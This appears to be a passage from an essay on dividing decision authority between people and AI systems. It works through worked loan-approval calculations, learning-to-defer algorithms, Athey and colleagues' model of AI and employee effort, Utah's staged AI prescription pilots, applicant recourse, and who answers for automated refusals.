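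This resembles Jeffrey's division of labour between scientists and the people they advise, but Agrawal and colleagues add that judgement takes mental effort. A bank may therefore skip it, for example by keeping the software's default cutoff.

Better prediction can make some types of judgement more valuable and others less, as the same economists show in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Something similar can happen in lending. Suppose an agency reports a 10 per cent risk of default for every applicant. If a default costs the bank 8,000 euros, the threshold is 11.1 per cent and everyone gets a loan, but if it costs 10,000, the threshold is 9.1 per cent and nobody does, so the bank needs to think hard about that cost. If a better agency reports 2 per cent for half the applicants and 18 per cent for the rest, any cost between about 4,600 and 49,000 euros leads to the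 same decisions, so a rough estimate will do.

The opposite can happen among riskier applicants. If the agency reports a 30 per cent risk of default for all of them, the bank refuses them whether a default costs 8,000 or 10,000 euros. If a better score identifies some with a 10 per cent risk, whether they get loans depends on which of those amounts a default costs.

Agrawal and colleagues say that people exercise judgement when nobody can write down the aims of a decision in a form that software can use. For example, a bank can easily program in a loss of 9,000 euros, but would find it harder to program in what it means for a village to lose its only bakery. Agrawal and colleagues also show that people will delegate some decisions to machines even when human input would have made the decisions better. That can be sensible if the improvement is small and the human input is expensive.

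### When a human review is worth its cost

The loan example shows how a bank could decide which cases to give to a person. The bank earns 1,000 euros on a repaid loan and loses 9,000 on a default, so its threshold is a 10 per cent chance of default. Suppose an officer's review costs 300 euros.

First take an officer who can always tell who will default. If an applicant's probability of default, p, is below 10 per cent, the bank would lend without a review. The review then helps only by catching a defaulter, which saves 9,000 euros. It is worth its cost when

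9,000 × p > 300, or p > 3.3 per cent

If p is above 10 per cent, the bank would refuse without a review, so the review helps by finding someone who would repay. That gains 1,000 euros, and the review is worth its cost when

1,000 × (1 − p) > 300, or p < 70 per cent

The bank should therefore consult a perfect reviewer about anyone with a probability between 3.3 and 70 per cent.

Now take an officer who catches half of the defaulters and wrongly flags a tenth of the people who would repay. Below 10 per cent, the savings on the defaulters he catches have to cover both his fee and the profit lost on good borrowers he flags:

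0.5 × 9,000 × p − 0.1 × 1,000 × (1 − p) > 300, or p > 8.7 per cent

Above 10 per cent, the profit on the good borrowers he clears has to cover his fee and the losses on the defaulters he misses:

0.9 × 1,000 × (1 − p) − 0.5 × 9,000 × p > 300, or p < 11.1 per cent

So he is worth consulting only between 8.7 and 11.1 per cent. The table gives the bank's average gain or loss per applicant, in euros, if it follows the reviewer's advice:

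| Probability of default | No review | Perfect reviewer | Imperfect reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 800 | 680 | 492 |
| 5% | 500 | 650 | 330 |
| 9% | 100 | 610 | 114 |
| 10% | 0 | 600 | 60 |
| 12% | 0 | 580 | −48 |
| 30% | 0 | 400 | −1,020 |

The range is narrow mainly because of the officer's mistakes. Even if he worked for free, the bank should follow his advice only when an applicant's probability of default is between 2.2 and 16.7 per cent. If he clears an applicant with a 30 per cent probability of default, that probability falls only to about 19 per cent, so the bank should still refuse the loan.

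A more informative score can leave the reviewer with nothing to do. If the agency reports a 10 per cent risk of default for all 1,000 applicants, having him review everyone raises the bank's profit from zero to 60,000 euros. If the agency instead reports 2 per cent for half of them and 18 per cent for the other half, the bank earns 400,000 euros by lending to the first half without a review. Neither group's risk is in the range where consulting him is worthwhile.

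The calculation assumes that the officer is equally good at every level of risk and adds information that the score lacks. An officer who catches defaulters only by noticing missed payments that the agency has already counted adds nothing to the score. The bank would therefore need to measure how well he distinguishes between applicants with the same score. The bail study described earlier suggests that reliable estimates for one person require a very large number of cases.

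### Algorithms that learn when to defer

Software can make this calculation itself and pass some cases to a person. A simple design passes on every case in which the model's prediction is uncertain. In 2018 the computer scientists David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed "learning to defer", a method that also takes into account how well the person decides. The model learns from past cases that include the person's decisions, and passes on new cases in which the person is likely to do better.

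The two designs can send the officer very different applicants. A model that referred the cases closest to 50 per cent would send the imperfect officer people the bank should not lend to even if he cleared them. A model that had learned how often he is wrong would send him those close to 10 per cent. If it had also learned that he was unusually good at judging restaurants, it could send him restaurant owners from a wider range of probabilities.

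Such a model needs data on how past cases turned out, but a bank does not find out whether the people it refused would have repaid. The model's information about an officer can also become outdated as he gains experience, or when someone else takes over his job.

Setting the rule for deferring is a further decision right, because the rule determines which applicants a person reviews. The rule depends on values as well as on accuracy. If the bank also assigns a value of 500 euros to the applicant's interest in getting credit, as in the earlier example, the imperfect officer is worth consulting when the applicant's risk is between 9.7 and 17.9 per cent. An applicant with a 12 per cent risk, whom the bank would previously have refused without a review, now gets a review. The board should therefore approve the rule for deferring along with the threshold, instead of leaving it to whoever trains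 the model.

### How better software can make people careless

So far we have assumed that the officer is equally good whoever has the last word. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, drop that assumption. They adapt Aghion and Tirole's model to an organisation that can give the last word to an employee or an AI system. The AI finds the organisation's best option with a certain probability and otherwise has nothing to recommend. The employee can also find out which options are good, but only by making an effort, and then picks the one he likes best. If the one with the last word finds nothing, the organisation follows the other's recommendation.

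Suppose the best option is worth 100 points to the bank and the officer's favourite is worth 90. The AI finds the best option half the time. With the last word, the officer investigates hard enough to succeed 80 per cent of the time. Without it, he succeeds only 40 per cent of the time, because his work matters only when the AI has found nothing. The bank's average results are:

- officer has the last word: 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 82 points;
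- AI has the last word: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 90 = 68 points.

The bank does better by leaving the decision to the officer, although his aims differ slightly from its own. If his favourite option were worth only 50 points to the bank, it would get 50 points by giving him the last word and 60 by giving it to the AI. In the model, the AI should always have the last word if its chance of finding the best option is at least as high as the share of the possible value provided by the employee's favourite option.

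A more reliable AI lowers the employee's effort further. In one version that Athey and colleagues work through, the employee's chance of success falls by one percentage point for every point that the AI's rises. If an officer's favourite is worth 90 points to the bank, the bank gets 90 points without AI, but only 72.5 if it gives the last word to an AI that succeeds half the time. The AI has to succeed more than 89 per cent of the time before the bank is better off than with no AI. This version shows how an accurate tool can make an organisation's decisions worse, but it exaggerates the danger because it assumes that an officer without AI always finds out everything he needs to know.

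Athey and colleagues identify four kinds of AI that an organisation might choose:

- Replacement AI is so reliable that it should have the last word, and the organisation should keep improving it.
- Augmentation AI advises an employee who has the last word and whose effort hardly falls as the advice improves.
- Unreliable AI has the last word, but the organisation deliberately keeps it worse than it could be so that employees stay alert.
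- Antagonistic AI advises an employee who has the last word, and deliberately recommends options the employee dislikes so that he has a reason to investigate.

An example of augmentation in Miller's (2020) article for Stanford's business school is software that ranks loan applications but does not decide them. Miller also describes a hiring manager who prefers people like himself. An unbiased AI might antagonise him into reading every application, but the extra effort would not help the organisation because he would be looking for arguments for the candidates he already favoured.

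Some experimental evidence supports the effect on effort. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés with the help of AI. Big Think reports that recruiters with a better AI did worse than those with a weaker one. Those with the better AI spent less time on each résumé, followed the AI blindly and did not improve with practice. The effect is probably not universal, because people in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled gained more from AI when it was better than they were.

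Keeping a score unreliable on purpose would be hard to defend in lending. The model includes only the gains to the organisation and its employee, so it leaves out the applicants whom a less reliable score would wrongly turn away. A fairer way to keep loan officers alert would be to add old applications, whose outcomes are known, to the files they review.

### Transferring authority in stages

An organisation can also transfer a decision right gradually. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported in October that the state had approved an AI system from a company called Nolla Health. It writes first prescriptions for acne under physicians' oversight. Adults take a scan of their face and answer questions in an app. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's account of three stages:

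1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it.
2. For up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
3. After that, a physician reviews a 10 per cent sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the system has escalated.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives different intervals for the later stages, with daily reviews in the second and weekly samples in the third. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95 per cent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

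The AI takes over the right to decide cases from physicians after the first stage. After the second, physicians no longer check every case, even in retrospect. People keep other decision rights throughout. The AI can choose only from treatments approved in advance, which exclude oral medicines, and the state decides when the next stage begins.

Responsibility for harm does not move with the right to decide. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company fully responsible for monitoring the system. It also forbids the company to use its terms of service to disclaim legal liability for physical, medical or legal harm that the AI's output causes. A patient with a bad reaction can seek a remedy from the company whether or not a physician saw the prescription first.

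The conditions for moving on from the first stage are sensible but weak as statistical tests. If physicians would agree with only 93 per cent of the AI's prescriptions in the long run, there is still about a 29 per cent chance that agreement would reach 95 per cent among the first 100 patients. If one patient in 500 has a serious reaction, there is an 82 per cent chance that none of the first 100 will. The conditions may be good enough for acne creams, which rarely do serious harm, but a riskier drug would need a much longer first stage.

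Agreement between physicians and AI also doesn't establish accuracy, because both can make the same mistake. It helps to compare that agreement with how often physicians agree with each other. In an earlier Utah pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, the State of Utah reported that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with one another. Once agreement reaches that level, a further increase would be weak evidence of a better system, and the state would have to look at patient outcomes.

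In the last stage, people may take a long time to notice mistakes. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month, five of them for the wrong treatment but with no side effects. A 10 per cent sample will miss all five about 59 per cent of the time. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objected to earlier pilots with this design because they made human review episodic instead of continuous. That is true, but continuous review is expensive, and physicians who have approved hundreds of correct prescriptions may stop looking closely at them.

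Utah's critics also asked who had the right to adopt the system. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot, complaining that the state had gone ahead without consulting it. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, warns in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that after people accept one use of AI, they soon end up with much more of it than they had planned. Requiring written approval for each stage reduces this danger within a pilot, but not when the next company applies with a different drug.

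A bank could copy the three stages by having officers approve each of the software's decisions before it takes effect, then review every decision afterwards, then review only a sample. The officers should record their own decision before seeing the software's, because otherwise they may agree only out of deference.

### The applicant's part in the decision

The applicant holds none of the five rights, though reopening a case depends on her complaint. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) argues that discussions of human oversight usually focus on the professional who uses a system, and that they should also cover whether the person it affects has room to understand, question and reshape the decision.

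Ji points out that people often exercise authority before anyone decides a case, when they turn a need into a predicted cost or a risk into a probability. Research on "recourse" studies what a person could change to get a better result, such as paying off a card before applying again. But recourse usually begins after someone else has decided what the algorithm should predict. The baker could use it to have the telephone bill removed, but an applicant who thinks that paying a month late should not count as default could not use it to change the definition.

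Ji is mainly concerned with choices that shape a whole life, such as a career, and most loans matter less than that. The point about targets still applies, because an applicant can have good reason to question each of the rights. But some objections suit an individual complaint better than others. The bank can correct one person's record without affecting anyone else, but raising the threshold for one applicant because she argued well would be unfair to others with the same score.

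Objections to the threshold and the target therefore need a collective procedure. A credit union's members own it and elect its board, so they already have some formal authority over its threshold. Customers of an ordinary bank must rely on regulators or consumer groups. Few of these bodies could say much about an agency's definition of default unless the agency published it.

The timing of an objection matters too. In another of Utah's pilots, the company Legion Health uses AI to renew some psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the system must pass a case to a human clinician as soon as the patient asks for one. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that patients can ask at any point. This gives patients some say over who decides before the decision is made, whereas a right to complain applies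 only afterwards. If the baker had been able to ask for an officer before the bank decided, someone might have caught the mistake before the lease was lost.

### What the rival accounts imply

The philosophical accounts described earlier differ on what an agent is. The table applies six of them to the loan to show what each implies the bank should do. An asterisk marks entries stated in the source, at least in general terms, and the rest are inferred from the account.

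| | What to predict | Threshold | The case | Override | Reopening | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital humanism | People, who set the system's goals* | People | A person, where moral reasons conflict | A person | A human being whom anyone can reach* | Only people* |
| Meaningful human control | Must fit the relevant moral reasons* | Must fit the same reasons | Software may decide if it meets both conditions | Someone who understands the system | Needed when the system missed a relevant fact | At least one person who understands the system and accepts responsibility* |
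| Verbeek | Designers, who should anticipate effects on users* | The board | Officer and score together* | The officer, and the design should not discourage it | An officer, preferably before seeing the score | Designers*, and users for their own part |
| Floridi | The agency, as one contributor among several | Each lender, with an eye on what others do | Software can be the agent* | People may correct or disconnect the software* | The bank's staff | Everyone who contributed, unless exempt* |
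| Johnson | The agency's developers | The board | People and score together, but only people have intentions* | The officer | The bank's staff | Only people |
| Cecez-Kecmanovic | Those who draw the categories, mindful of whom they exclude | The same people | Not software alone* | Someone who can respond to the applicant | The applicant must be able to change the result | Those who take part in drawing the categories* |

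The last entry comes from Karen Barad, on whose theory Cecez-Kecmanovic builds.

The six accounts agree on several practical points. None implies that the score owes the baker an apology. All are compatible with people setting the target and the threshold, and all give reasons to let someone stop the software and reconsider a case. A bank could make these arrangements without deciding whether a score has any agency.

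These positions differ most on routine loan refusals. Meaningful human control and Floridi's view could both allow automating them. Cecez-Kecmanovic opposes this, and digital humanists would at least want a person to be available. A possible compromise is to let software approve loans by itself but never refuse them. A person would then review every application before it was refused, though someone would still have to watch for approved loans that borrowers cannot afford.

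The accounts also differ on how many people should be answerable. Meaningful human control requires at least one, while Floridi starts with everyone who contributed. A bank can satisfy both by naming one person applicants can turn to and letting her pursue the agency or the telephone company afterwards.

### What it costs to be answerable

The most profitable arrangement may leave applicants with nobody who can answer them. By the earlier calculation, the imperfect officer is worth consulting only for applicants whose estimated risk is between 8.7 and 11.1 per cent. Everyone above that range is refused without human review.

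Suppose that 100 applicants with a 12 per cent risk of default ask for a review, and the bank agrees to follow the officer's advice. On average, the officer approves about 79 of the 88 who would repay and six of the 12 who would default. After paying 30,000 euros for the reviews, the bank loses 4,800 euros. A bank interested only in profit would therefore refuse all 100 without reviewing them. But for about 60 euros each, 79 people who can repay get a loan they would otherwise have been refused. If the bank also counts a benefit of 500 euros to each borrower who repays and a harm of 2,000 euros to each who defaults, as in an earlier example, the reviews produce a net benefit of 22,800 euros.

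At a risk of 30 per cent, following the officer would cost the bank much more, 1,020 euros per applicant. The bank could still have him explain the refusal and correct mistakes in the record without letting him lend to people whose records are accurate, because answering applicants takes less authority than approving their loans.

Dividing a decision can make it harder to find someone who answers for it. In *Algorithmic governance and the diffusion of responsibility*, Heilbrunn (2026) distinguishes auditability, the ability to reconstruct how a decision was made, from accountability, which requires someone who can justify the decision and answer for its consequences. In his example of a rejected job applicant, as in the baker's case, everyone involved can explain their own contribution but nobody can account for the whole decision. He concludes that as organisations get better at tracing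 decisions, it becomes harder to find people who answer for them.

Heilbrunn supports this with examples rather than measurements, and a good record can also help identify who is responsible. If the bank keeps the minutes of the meeting where its board chose 8 per cent, the baker's lawyer can find out who voted for it. But Heilbrunn is right that when five people each answer for one decision right, no single person answers for the refusal.

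The bank could give that duty to its head of credit. She would need to understand the score, have the power to act on what she finds, and have enough time. If the bank refuses 10,000 people a year and she can look into 50 of them, she has formal authority over all the refusals but real authority over very few. She would also need enough staff to investigate the complaints she receives, and regular figures on the refusals that nobody complains about.
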